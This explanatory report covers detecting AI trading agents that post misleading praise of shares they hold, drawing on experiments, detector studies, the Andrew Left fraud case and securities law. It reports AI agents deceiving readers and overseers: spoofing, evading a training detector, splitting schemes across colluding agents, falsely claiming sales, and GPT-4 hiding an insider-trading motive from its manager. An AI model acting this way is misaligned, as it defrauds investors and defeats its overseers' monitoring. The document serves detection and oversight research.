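The honest agent praises the share four times as often when it owns it, so a monitor that compared only tone and holdings would flag both agents. But among cases with the same kind of forecast, the honest agent praises the share equally often whether or not it owns it, while the manipulator's holdings determine whether it praises the share.

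All of this evidence comes from the 20% of posts written while the agent's holdings disagreed with its forecast. The two can disagree when an agent is hedging another position, or when its forecast has changed and it has not finished selling. If an agent's holdings always matched its forecast, an honest agent and a manipulator would write the same posts, and a monitor could not tell them apart by tone.

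With many posts, a monitor can estimate the same thing with a regression:

$$M=a+bx+cN+e.$$

Here $M$ is the tone of a post, $x$ is the author's holding just before posting, $N$ measures the news and recent price moves, and $e$ is everything else. If $N$ captured everything the author knew, $b$ would be zero for an honest author and positive for a manipulator.

In practice, $N$ covers only public information. An analyst whose own research favors a company will buy the share and then praise it, which makes $b$ positive for an honest reason. The monitor can partly correct for this by looking at changes in holdings unrelated to the author's opinion, such as a fund selling shares because its clients withdrew money. If the fund's posts become less positive after such a sale and no news has arrived, research is unlikely to explain the change.

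The regression needs fairly little data because price noise affects neither tone nor holdings. Suppose that, facing similar news, an agent praises a share in 60% of its posts when it owns the share and in 40% when it is short. With about 50 posts in each state, that 20-point gap is about two standard errors. By comparison, detecting a modest effect on prices took about 400 returns, even using the posts.

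### Selling after the praise

The monitor can measure reversal as the share of the position that the author closes within a chosen time after posting:

$$R=1-\frac{x_{\text{after}}}{x_{\text{before}}}.$$

In the original round trip, $R$ is 100% because the posting agent sold all 1,000 shares. But a trader who closes every position within minutes would also score 100%, whether or not it posts. It is therefore more useful to compare $R$ after a trader's favourable posts with $R$ after the same trader's neutral posts.

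An author can also sell for honest reasons. It may have changed its mind, or a true post may have brought the price up to its estimate. The price should stay up after a true post, but the effect of a misleading one should fade.

### Following one post

To apply the test, a monitor aligns four records by time: the posts, the author's positions, the readers' orders and the author's later profit. Few monitors are legally allowed to combine all four. A recent criminal case shows what can be learned from them.

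On 1 June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left, a stock analyst who published as Citron Research, on 13 counts of securities fraud. *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes in detail one of his posts about the chip company Nvidia, from November 2018.

| Record | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Before the post | A message to a portfolio manager offering "fast money" and asking for a thesis that Nvidia was oversold |
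| Position | Call options, which gain when the share rises, bought that morning and expiring three days later |
| Post | "Citron buys $NVDA", with a prediction of $165 while the share traded at about $143.64 |
| Market's response | A rise to about $150 within two hours |
| Exit | Left sold everything he had bought before the post, less than two hours after it |
| Profit | At least $960,000 |

The post predicted that Nvidia would rise by about $21, and Left sold after it had risen by about a third of that. The stock closed at $154 that day and fell to $144 the next. The evidence is weakest on the readers' orders, because prosecutors' account does not identify who bought. Those orders are inferred from the price rise, and other news could have contributed to it.

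Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), a law firm's account of the trial, reports that the government relied on the conflict between Left's published views and his trades, and did not argue that his reports were false. Left had often placed orders in advance to close his positions at prices far from his published targets. Such an order is better evidence of manipulation than a quick sale, because it shows that he planned the exit before seeing how readers responded. One of his posts, "Citron buys $NVDA", was true, so a fact-checker looking only at the posts could have missed the scheme.

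The case also leaves much room for dispute. The jury acquitted Left on four counts, each about trades in a particular company. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Andrew Left Found Guilty of Securities Fraud* (2026) reports that Left said the jury "got it wrong" and hinted at an appeal. In Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, said the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence". Short sellers commonly bet against a company, publish their criticism and then close the bet, and some of their criticism is correct.

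Some short sellers now disclose more fully that they plan to close their positions after publishing. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that Muddy Waters used to say it would begin closing a "substantial majority" of its position on publication, and has added the words "possibly all". Readers of that notice know about the exit in advance. A monitor should therefore compare an author's trades with what the author said about them, and not treat every fast exit as deception.

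### What detectors achieve without the author's positions

The detectors described here use posts, prices or orders, but not the author's holdings, so they cannot apply the test above. They can still find events that look like a pump and dump.

In *Detecting Pump&Dump Stock Market Manipulation from Online Forums*, Nam and Skillicorn (2023) tried to recognise pumps from the language of Reddit posts about penny stocks. They collected 18,555 posts and about 313,000 comments from October 2019 to June 2020. Nobody had established which posts were manipulative, so they labelled a post as a pump and dump if the share's price and volume both rose more than two standard deviations above their averages for the previous five days, and the price then dropped. They excluded the steeper half of the price rises, reasoning that those were more likely to reflect real news.

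Their best overall model, a neural network trained on posts and comments, gave these results:

| | Labelled pump and dump | Not labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the post | 2,304 | 2,068 |
| Model did not flag it | 702 | 13,481 |

The model's accuracy, the share of all posts it classified correctly, was 85%. That sounds good, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 84%, since 84% of the posts had no pump-and-dump label. The F1 score avoids this problem by leaving out the 13,481 correct decisions not to flag. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that had the label (53%), with recall, the share of labelled posts that the model flagged (77%):

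$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=62\%.$$

A program that never flagged anything would have an F1 score of zero.

Even the F1 score only measures agreement with the labels, which can be wrong. In one post labelled as a pump and dump, the writer asked whether anyone understood why a healthcare stock had shot up, and seems to have noticed the rise rather than caused it. A deliberate pump that nobody believed would count as innocent because the price never moved. The study of 4.57 million news articles found that prices also tend to rise and then fall after some ordinary news.

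Researchers can get better labels when manipulators announce what they are doing. For *The Doge of Wall Street*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2021) joined Telegram and Discord groups whose organisers name a cryptocurrency at a set time and tell members to buy it. They trained a detector using 317 of these events and trading data, mainly the sudden increase in orders to buy at any price. It reached 98.2% precision and 91.2% recall, an F1 score of 94.5%.

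Part of this success came from the data, not the labels. The new detector used 25-second blocks of orders, while an older one that used hourly prices and volumes had an F1 score of 63% on the same events. Announced pumps are also unusually easy to spot, because hundreds of people buy at the same moment. A single reading agent that buys 300 shares leaves a much fainter trace.

The 98.2% precision also applies only to the three days around each known pump. In the rest of the two weeks of data collected for each pump, the detector flagged 86 more events that La Morgia and colleagues could not match to any announcement. They believe nearly all were real pumps whose organisers had deleted the evidence or used private groups. If all 86 were false alarms, precision would fall to about 76%.

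The same study shows why market data can't replace data on what traders hold. After some tuning, its detector also picked up "crowd pumps", in which many people on social media urge one another to buy, as in the 2021 rush into the cryptocurrency Dogecoin. The orders look similar, but organisers and participants often encouraged each other to hold what they bought. An organiser who holds doesn't show the reversal that the test requires.

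### Combining attention with prices

*AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) proposes a system that looks for periods when returns, volatility and public attention all rise above their usual levels. The system found 233 suspicious periods in daily data from 2024 for 24 US shares and funds. Neela presents them as candidates for human review, not as findings of manipulation.

The run provides little evidence about whether attention data help. Neela simulated the attention series, with spikes and decay like those of real interest, instead of collecting posts or searches. The data also had no labels, so nobody can calculate how many of the 233 periods involved manipulation or how many cases the system missed.

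The top of the ranking is also probably a product of limited early data. All 15 of the highest-ranked periods began on 10 January 2024, the third trading day in the data. The system compares each return with the previous 20 trading days, so on that date it had almost no history to use. Meta's score of 7.2 million comes almost entirely from adding up squared deviations over three days, which implies at least one daily return more than 1,500 standard deviations from normal. Neela acknowledges that early data inflated the scores, and links the periods to market-wide volatility around inflation news, which would also make them poor candidates for manipulation.

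### Dates from enforcement cases

Regulators occasionally publish the dates on which they believe manipulation occurred. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) uses 18 such dates from an order by India's securities regulator. The order alleges that a firm traded heavily in the shares that make up a bank index to move the index, and profited through options on it. The case involved no posts, but the price pattern resembles a pump and dump.

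Chen and Hybinette's detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress ordinary data and reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, so a large error marks an unusual moment. They gave it each option's price, its implied volatility, and how fast its sensitivity to the index was changing. They trained it on data from 2022, which contained none of the regulator's dates, set the alarm threshold on data from 2023, and fixed all settings before testing on data from 2024.

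The test year had 209 trading days, ten of them on the regulator's list. The autoencoder flagged 41 days, including all ten. Flagging 41 days at random would have caught about two. With only ten listed days, though, the 95% interval for recall runs from 69% to 100%. The other 31 flagged days were not on the list, so precision was 24%.

Those 31 days may not all be false alarms, because the regulator examined only the 30 most profitable days in detail and could have missed the same conduct on a less profitable day. Chen and Hybinette therefore call the 24% a lower bound. They also found that the three inputs contributed to the unlisted alerts in almost the same proportions as to the listed ones, though they accept that any extreme day might show the same pattern. The two highest-scoring unlisted days were 4 and 5 June 2024, when India's election results came out.

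The missing labels also make recall uncertain. Suppose the firm had manipulated the market on ten of the 31 unlisted alert days, and on another ten of the 168 days that the detector did not flag. Precision would rise to 49%, but recall would fall from 100% to 67%. The listed dates are also open to question, because the order is interim and contested.

Public data don't show who is trading. On 10 July 2024, the index barely moved in the final hour, and several of the detectors that Chen and Hybinette tried missed the day. The regulator's records, which identified the traders, showed aggressive trading that made up more than 35% of that hour's volume in futures on the index's shares.

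The table shows how differently these systems got their labels, which makes their scores hard to compare.

| Study | Source of labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and Skillicorn | Shape of price and volume | 77% | 53% |
| La Morgia and colleagues | Organisers' announcements | 91% | 98% |
| Chen and Hybinette | Regulator's contested order | 10 of 10 | 24% |
| Neela | None | Unknown | Unknown |

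### Schemes that span several agents

A monitor could instead check each transaction before it goes through. Li and colleagues tested such a check in their simulated cryptocurrency market, where they prompted some of the ten agents to run a pump and dump. Over eight runs, the agents wrote 6,037 messages. In four of the runs, a language model reviewed each financial request and allowed it, flagged it or blocked it. Flagged requests still went through, as did all messages.

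The reviewing model received the request and a few recent messages from the same agent, but not what the other agents had written. It labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as possible misconduct and blocked 503 of them. It blocked 45.8% of the requests it labelled as pump and dump, compared with 11.2% of those it labelled as coordinated manipulation. A sale by a token's creator can look suspicious by itself, but recognising coordination requires seeing what several agents do. These figures are not detection rates, because the same model produced both the label and the verdict.

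Li and colleagues reconstructed one scheme from start to finish. An agent, GoldenWhale, created a token named MOON, kept 35 million units, and privately asked another agent, CryptoGuru, to build enthusiasm for it. CryptoGuru bought 0.95 million, publicly predicted that the price would rise three- to fivefold, and privately proposed a date to sell. A small investor, HappyTrader, bought 1.77 million and cited CryptoGuru's analysis.

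In the next round both organisers announced that they had sold some of their tokens, but the check had blocked their sales and they still held everything. A monitor that compared messages with balances would have caught these false statements at once. Much later, the check blocked GoldenWhale's attempts to sell in four consecutive rounds. In the fifth it flagged a similar request without blocking it, and GoldenWhale's balance fell to zero.

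The episode shows two weaknesses in a test that compares a single account's holdings with the tone of its posts. CryptoGuru did the public promotion, but GoldenWhale owned about 37 times as much, so CryptoGuru's holdings alone greatly understate the motive behind its posts. A monitor has to add up the holdings of accounts that are working together. It also has to watch for long enough, because GoldenWhale exited about 50 rounds after the promotion.

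Li and colleagues had complete message logs but could not show that anyone lost money. HappyTrader spent about 4,000 simulated dollars and seems to have recovered that sum by selling only half its tokens. The logs lacked an identifier linking each request to the resulting change in balances, so a change could have come from another trade in the same round. The experiment also had no runs with honest promoters, so it can't show how often the same reconstruction would flag an innocent group.

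### Why most alerts would be false

If manipulators are rare, even an accurate detector has the same problem as the earlier alarm for high trading volume. Take 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are manipulators. A detector catches 90% of manipulators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 manipulators and 999 innocent accounts, so only 8% of its alerts are correct:

$$\frac{0.9\times100}{0.9\times100+0.01\times99{,}900}=\frac{90}{1{,}089}\approx 8\%.$$

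Its accuracy is still 99%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching the remaining manipulators.

| Manipulators caught | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A detector's published precision can be misleading if manipulation is much more common in the test than in real trading. Chen and Hybinette tested a detector on thinly traded US shares. It flagged 30 of the 31 days on which a Securities and Exchange Commission complaint alleged manipulation, but also 28 of the 49 comparison days, so its precision was 52%. The alleged days made up 39% of the test. If only 1% of days involved manipulation, and the comparison days were typical of the rest, fewer than 2% of the detector's alerts would be correct.

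A second test can remove most of the false alarms if it relies on different evidence. In the example, a monitor could screen all 100,000 accounts using public posts and prices, then obtain trading records for only the 1,089 it flagged. If the holdings-and-tone test had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, it would leave 81 manipulators and about ten innocent accounts. In reality the mistakes would overlap, because an enthusiastic short-term trader could look suspicious on both tests. Two detectors that both look for a price rise and fall would overlap even more, so the second would add little.

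### Measuring what a detector misses

To estimate how many manipulators it has missed, a monitor could investigate a random sample of the accounts it did not flag. The sample must be large when manipulation is rare. If investigators checked 3,000 such accounts and found no manipulation, they could be 95% confident that the rate among unflagged accounts was below 0.1%. There could still be about 99 manipulators among the 98,911 unflagged accounts in the example, nearly as many as there were in the whole population at the start.

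Enforcement cases are also a biased sample, because they favour schemes that made enough money to attract attention and left evidence a court would accept. They also arrive late. Left was convicted more than seven years after the Nvidia post. None of the labelled cases here involves an agent that learned to manipulate from its own profits, so a detector that recognises human schemes might do worse on such an agent. Simulations can supply labels, since researchers can record everything an agent does, but error rates measured in a simulation apply only to that simulated market.

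Error rates can also go out of date, because manipulators can adapt to countermeasures. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that fraudulent agents on a simulated social platform did this.

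## What can be learned by testing the agents and keeping their records?

A monitor that sees only posts, trades and prices has to infer why an agent wrote a post. The firm that runs the agent, or an auditor with access to it, can change one thing, run the agent again and compare the results.

### Four tests of a posting agent

Each test changes one link between the agent's holdings, its posts and its profit.

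| Change | What stays the same | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Switch posting off | The trained agent's trading rule | The total effect of the posts on profit |
| Randomise the tone | The number and timing of posts | The value of choosing the tone, as opposed to just adding posts |
| Change the agent's holdings | The order book it observes | Whether its position affects its tone |
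| Make readers deaf to the posts | The agent still writes them | Whether the readers' response produces the profit or the posting pattern |

A manipulator should earn less when testers remove its posts, randomize their tone or hide them from readers. The tone of its posts should also change with its holdings.

Byrd's main comparison resembles switching posting off, but it seems to have used separately trained agents, which may have learned different trading habits by chance. A tester could instead train one agent, save a copy and run it twice on the same recorded hour with the same random numbers, once with posts and once without. The runs would be identical until a post changed one of the reader's orders, so any difference in profit would come from the posts.

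The tester can randomise the tone by shuffling the agent's own tones among its posts, which preserves the overall mix of praise and criticism. If profit doesn't change, the agent gained nothing from choosing when to praise or criticise, and any benefit from posting came from the extra posts themselves.

The holdings test is the easiest to run because it doesn't require a market. Once trained, Byrd's agent follows a policy that is a fixed function of what it observes. A tester can enter the same order-book data three times, with the agent owning 1,000 shares, owning none and being short 1,000, and record the tone each time. Price noise can't affect the result. The tester also controls everything the agent observes, which avoids the outside monitor's main difficulty of not knowing what the author knew.

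A match between tone and holdings could still be a by-product of using one network to produce both the trade and the tone. Training a second agent with readers that do not respond to its posts, the comparison proposed earlier, would show whether it is. For an agent that has finished training, stopping its only reader from responding to posts is equivalent to switching posting off. If there are several readers, the tester can stop them from responding one at a time to find out which of them the profit depends on.

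Randomising the tone of posts in a live market would mean publishing arbitrary opinions about a real company. A firm could instead withhold a random half of the agent's posts and compare what readers do after a post is published with what they do after one is withheld.

### How many trials a profit comparison needs

If each arm trains its own agents, the tester needs many trials. Averaging the variances in Byrd's tables over the nine symbols and both arms gives a standard deviation, σ, of about $1,870 a day. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of Δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs

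$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}=\frac{2\times7.84\times1{,}870^2}{270^2}\approx750\text{ trials}.$$

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%.

| True gain per day | Trials needed per arm |
|---|---|
| $540 | 190 |
| $270 | 750 |
| $135 | 3,000 |
| $50 | 22,000 |

With 180 trials per arm, Byrd had about a 28% chance of detecting a true gain of $270. The chance reached 80% only if the true gain was about $550, which would have doubled the agent's profit.

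The calculation assumes that trials are independent and divided equally among the same nine symbols, and that profits vary as much as they did in Byrd's experiment. It also assumes that the true gain is $270, which is the most doubtful assumption because that estimate is so uncertain.

Running the same saved agent with and without posts would need fewer trials, because the two results would tend to rise and fall together. About 375 pairs would be enough if their correlation were 0.5, and about 75 if it were 0.9.

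### Replaying a decision without one item

To find out whether a post caused a reading agent's order, a tester can restore everything the agent had when it decided, remove the post and let the agent decide again. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this method to agents that search for documents. It deletes one document from the search results and reruns the agent from that step, with everything before the deletion unchanged.

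One rerun is not enough if the agent's decisions vary by chance. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined 2,957 runs of language-model agents that handled compliance alerts and data errors. Depending on the model and task, every run gave the same decision in 64% to 100% of cases. These percentages also depend on how many times each case is run. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs will all agree 43% of the time.

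The tester therefore has to repeat the decision several times both with and without the post. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) uses a strict rule for comparing the results. If a deletion is predicted to reduce a response, the response must become at most half as common, and the 95% intervals for the two rates must not overlap. If a tester applied this rule to a single order, with ten runs with the post and ten without, a fall from nine purchases to one would pass, but a fall from eight to two would not.

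The tester also has to freeze the data that the agent can look up, because otherwise a different decision could be due to a changed price. Khatchadourian notes that a saved list of answers may not be enough, because the agent may ask different questions the second time.

Removing one post at a time can miss a coordinated campaign. Suppose two accounts make the same claim, and either post alone would make the reader buy. Removing just one would not change the decision, so the test would show no effect for either post. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among an agent's interacting steps, and the same method could be applied to posts. The tester adds the posts in many random orders and, each time, credits the post that changes the decision. On average, each of these two posts would get half the credit.

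A post can also affect an agent's later trades through its memory. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* gives an invented example in which an agent reads an altered headline on Day 1, stores a favourable view of the company, and buys shares on Days 3 and 5. Removing the headline from the Day 5 inputs would not remove the stored view, so the tester has to start the replay on Day 1.

### Checking where a post came from

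Replay can show that a post caused an order, but true news causes orders too. A provenance check tests whether the item came from the source it names. In the invented example, the news provider's records do not contain the altered headline, so a reviewer can tell that someone changed it along the way.

Wang and Saxena propose a stricter version in which an agent acts only on claims that the company has signed, such as those in an official filing. They acknowledge that a signature proves who made a claim but not that it is true, and that genuine early reports are often unsigned. Provenance would also do little against a posting agent that openly gives its opinion under its own account name, but it would let a reader keep a reliable record of each author's past posts.

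Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that reads only the text can't solve the problem, because a false report of an executive's arrest can look exactly like a true one. They propose five defences that use other evidence or restrict the agent's response, such as requiring independent sources to agree and limiting how much one unverified item can change a position. They tested only one of these, the team with an aggregator described earlier, which resisted false news far better than a single agent. A larger model and cautious settings gave only partial protection, and debate gave none.

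The single agent did have one protection of its own, because it mostly ignored news about other companies. When Wang and Saxena gave it a false story about a different stock, it changed only 7% of its decisions.

The main uncertainty about the aggregator is whether it also ignores true news. On ordinary news, its team made the same decision as the single agent for all eight stocks, but eight matches are compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 31%. Only one of the eight decisions was a trade, so the test gives little evidence of how the team would respond to a genuine report that called for a trade. Wang and Saxena recommend that future studies report both how often a defence blocks real news and how many attacks it stops.

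### Looking inside the model

A tester can also examine the numbers a language model computes while it reads. For example, the tester can train a small classifier, called a probe, on those numbers to recognise when someone has tampered with the text.

In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) tested probes on the price-setting agents mentioned earlier. The agents' rival changed only how market data were presented, for example by writing prices as words or adding "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand." Lee and Park recorded the internal activity of four small models just before the models answered, then trained each probe on some runs and tested it on others.

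The simplest probes ranked every attacked example above every normal one in all eleven combinations of model and attack that Lee and Park could evaluate. But detecting an attack did not reveal whether it did harm. Lee and Park counted an attack as successful if it moved an index of the firms' profits by more than 0.5. In four of the eleven combinations the index moved less than that, in one case by only 0.16, and the probes detected those attacks just as well.

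The probes may have recognised little more than an extra sentence or an unusual number format, which a simple text search could also find. A trading firm would need a probe that separates misleading posts from honest ones written in the same style. Lee and Park did not test whether their probes could do this, or whether they would recognise a new kind of attack. Probes also require access to a model's internal activity, which companies that sell the use of their models online usually do not provide.

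Their experiment also shows that limiting an agent's actions may not protect it. On their profit index, 0 is what firms would make in ordinary competition and 1 is the most they could make together. The pessimistic sentence lowered the index for GPT-4o's market from 0.61 to −1.88. Deleting the sentence before the model read it raised the index to 0.08, but limiting how far the model could change its price raised it only to −1.60. Deleting all commentary would be a poor solution for a trader, though, because some of it is informative.

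### The records a reviewer would need

A reviewer can replay a decision only if the firm saved what went into it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the November 2026 survey, lists ten kinds of record, which it calls signals. The table applies them to a suspicious post that may have led an agent to buy. The survey requires the five in bold for reconstructing a single decision.

| Record | What it could show about the purchase |
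|---|---|
| **Reasoning and confidence** | Why the agent claimed to be buying, and how sure it claimed to be |
| **Time-stamped inputs** | Whether the agent received the post before it placed the order |
| **Model version and configuration** | Which model and prompt processed the post |
| Messages between agents | Whether one agent passed the claim to another |
| Evaluation over time | Whether the agent's earlier confidence proved justified |
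| State and memory | Whether the agent stored the claim and used it later |
| **Order linked to intent** | Which reason and authorisation belonged to the order |
| **Human intervention** | Who approved or overrode the order |
| External records | Whether the broker's records match the agent's |
| Identical-input replay | Whether the agent makes the same decision again |

The studies that the survey reviewed record at most three of the five. The survey describes this result as provisional because one person classified the studies, often from summaries. It also covers only published research, and firms may keep fuller records privately.

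The agent's own explanation is the easiest record to collect but the least reliable. In one experiment that the survey describes, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. In another, the inputs that models named as important to their financial judgements did not match the inputs that had driven the results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* therefore treats an explanation as a claim to check against records that the agent cannot alter.

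Byrd's posting agent could not explain its actions. The language model that wrote its posts had no information about the agent's holdings, so the model's explanation of why a post was favourable would not be evidence of the agent's motive.

If an agent keeps learning, the firm would also need to save copies of its policy as it changes. An auditor could then run the holdings test on each copy to find out when the agent's tone began to follow its position.

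Reviewers should examine more than the trades that lost money. The survey cites a study of attacks on teams of trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero. A firm would have a better chance of finding attacks that caused no loss if it also replayed a random sample of decisions.

### Training an agent against a detector

A firm could also try to prevent manipulation by using a detector during training. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tried this with the agent that had learned to place deceptive orders. His detector examined the agent's last 20 order actions and produced a score, D, between 0 (no sign of spoofing) and 1. When the agent closed a profitable position, the program reduced its reward from r to

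$$r'=r(1-D).$$

A $100 profit therefore counted as $100 if the score was 0 and as $10 if the score was 0.9. In a second method, the program scored each action the agent was considering and made the agent less likely to choose the suspicious ones.

The next table gives average results per simulated day. The last column covers the traders that relied on the order book, except the fastest one, which Byrd reported separately.

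| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Profit per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rule | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learner unable to spoof | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Both methods lowered the detector score by about 90% or more, and the agents still earned about forty times as much as the honest rule. Byrd concludes that the agents remained profitable without learning to spoof.

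The other traders' losses leave it unclear whether the penalised agents stopped misleading them. Each order-book trader lost about fifty times as much alongside a penalised agent as alongside an honest one. The penalised agents may have found a legitimate way to profit from these traders, since they could use kinds of orders that the restricted learner could not. They may also have kept misleading the traders in a way that the detector did not recognise. Byrd defined spoofing in this experiment as a high detector score, so the score can't distinguish between these explanations. A version of the deaf-reader test could help by hiding the agent's unfilled orders from the other traders and measuring how much of its profit disappeared.

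The detector was almost perfect on its test data, but all its examples of spoofing came from variations of one hand-written strategy. Byrd acknowledges that the method can discourage only behaviour the detector recognises. He also cites earlier work in which a spoofing agent learned to avoid detection by making its orders look like those of a market maker.

Another weakness of multiplying the reward is that a profitable manipulation stays profitable unless the score reaches 1. If every sale had received the unrestricted learner's average score of 0.755, that agent would still have kept about $15,100 of its daily reward, 37 times what the learner unable to spoof earned. Scores at the moment of sale may have been higher than this average, in which case the agent would have kept less. A fixed fine larger than the likely gain would avoid this problem, but it would penalize wrongly flagged agents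 more severely.

Byrd's later study suggests applying similar methods to posts. An agent trained against a detector that scores the text could learn to use milder wording that still influences the reader. If the detector flagged quick sales after praise, the agent could learn to wait longer before selling. The firm should keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the finished agent, ideally tests that measure how readers' orders change.

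An agent could also avoid a detector by dividing the scheme with others. In *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, a student project that extended the spoofing experiment, Warlick (2024) found that a more advanced learner also discovered spoofing, though it often learned to profit honestly instead. Warlick's detector was 99.9% accurate, but it became impractical when several agents shared their plans and traded through separate connections to the exchange. With 20 connections, a detector that had to check every group of two or more would have to check over a million groups. Agents could divide a posting scheme in the same way, with one writing the posts and another holding the shares.

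## What would a regulator have to prove, and who holds the records?

Tests can show that the tone of what an agent writes follows its holdings and that its profit depends on how readers respond. To bring a fraud case, a regulator usually also has to prove what a person knew or intended. If the scheme was unintended, there may be no person with the required knowledge or intent.

Suppose a trading firm gives an agent a social media account and the sole goal of maximising profit. The agent learns to post misleading praise of shares it holds and to sell them once readers have bought. No employee told it to do this, and at first none notices. The firm is responsible for the posts and the trades because it runs both accounts, but it is much less clear that the firm committed fraud. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises the view of Tom Lin, a law professor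 at Temple University, that securities law was designed for people with "discernable bad intentions" and is hard to apply to algorithms, which have no culpable mental state.

### State of mind in US law

The main US fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, bans misleading statements and deceptive schemes connected with buying or selling securities. It requires proof of *scienter*, which the Supreme Court defined in 1976 as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Lower courts also accept recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a danger so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act separately bans manipulating prices through trades, but only if the trader's purpose was to induce others to buy or sell.

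Courts usually judge a company's state of mind by that of the people who made or approved its statements. At the trial of Andrew Left, prosecutors had his message about "fast money" and the orders he had placed in advance to close his positions. The firm's agent might also place its exit order before it posts, but that order would be evidence of how the policy behaves but not of what anyone at the firm knew.

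It can also be hard to prove that a post was false. US courts generally treat an opinion as false if the speaker does not sincerely hold it or if it rests on untrue facts. Both tests are hard to apply to Byrd's agent, because it produced no forecast that its posts could contradict. A post that invents a fact is easier to challenge, such as the one in Byrd's experiment about a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened.

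The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has an easier option under parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, where it has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Those parts cover deception in the sale of securities, so they fit an agent that praises shares and then sells them. However, private investors generally cannot sue under section 17(a), and criminal prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully.

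### The EU's test

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation mainly by its effect on other traders. The definition covers trades, orders and other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. If the signal comes from false or misleading information, the regulator must also show that whoever spread the information knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading.

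One of the regulation's examples nearly describes the posting agent. In it, someone takes a position, voices an opinion about the asset in the media, and profits from the opinion's effect on the price without properly disclosing the position. The example does not require the opinion to be false or the person to intend to deceive.

| Rule | State of mind to prove | Case against the firm |
|---|---|---|
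| US fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Intent or recklessness | Weak until someone at the firm notices |
| US manipulation through trades (section 9(a)(2)) | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Weak, because the deception is in the posts |
| US fraud in a sale (parts of section 17(a)) | Negligence | Plausible if the firm skipped reasonable tests |
| EU misleading information | Knew or ought to have known | Plausible for the same reason |
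| EU opinion with an undisclosed position | None | Strong if the posts moved the price |

The rule in the last row requires proof of cause rather than state of mind. The regulator would have to show that the firm profited from the opinion's effect on the price, and a modest effect can take hundreds of posts to detect. A firm could also avoid this rule by disclosing the agent's position in each post. The regulator would then have to show that the posts themselves were misleading.

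### When the firm finds out

A firm may launch an agent without knowing that it will praise whatever it owns and then sell to the readers. If a compliance officer later sees the agent doing this and the firm decides to leave it running, that decision looks at least reckless. The case could therefore depend on when the officer found out.

This gives firms an incentive not to test their agents, because a firm that finds the pattern has created evidence of its own knowledge, while one that never tests can plead ignorance. Negligence and "ought to have known" standards reduce this incentive because they also cover what a careful firm would have discovered. The holdings test described earlier requires few resources, so a firm would struggle to argue that checking its own agent was unreasonable.

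Whether the danger was obvious from the start is more debatable. A prosecutor could cite Byrd's study as a published warning. The defence could answer that the study's main result could be due to chance and that nobody has replicated it. The spoofing experiments might be stronger evidence for the prosecutor, because they show more clearly that an agent rewarded only for profit can learn to deceive.

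### Three ways to change the rules

Goldstein argues that regulators may have to stop relying on proof of intent or explicit communication when they investigate collusion. They rely on it because people find it hard to coordinate without talking, but his simulated agents coordinated through prices alone. His argument is strongest for schemes like this that leave no messages. An agent that posts public messages at least leaves investigators a statement to examine.

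*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* proposes replacing the EU's "scienter-based assessment", which is based on intent or knowledge, with a definition of manipulation that emphasises harm to the market. The EU's rules already depend less on intent than the American ones, but their "ought to have known" standard is still a test of knowledge.

A test based on harm would be hard to apply to Byrd's results. The posts cost the reading agent almost nothing, so a court that looked only at the reader would find no harm. The test would have to count losses across the whole market, which are harder to trace to a post. It would also need an exception for honest analysts, whose mistaken opinions can cost investors far more than a small manipulation does.

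Lin proposes harsher penalties for financial firms whose AI commits misconduct and leniency for firms that tried to prevent it. He draws on the US sentencing guidelines, which give a convicted company a "culpability score" that falls if it had a good compliance programme. Leniency would give firms a reason to run tests that might incriminate them. Critics object that regulating case by case leaves firms unsure of the rules and can punish the same violation unequally. Lin accepts that regulators would need to publish clear guidance. Under his proposal, a regulator would still have to prove a violation before setting the penalty.

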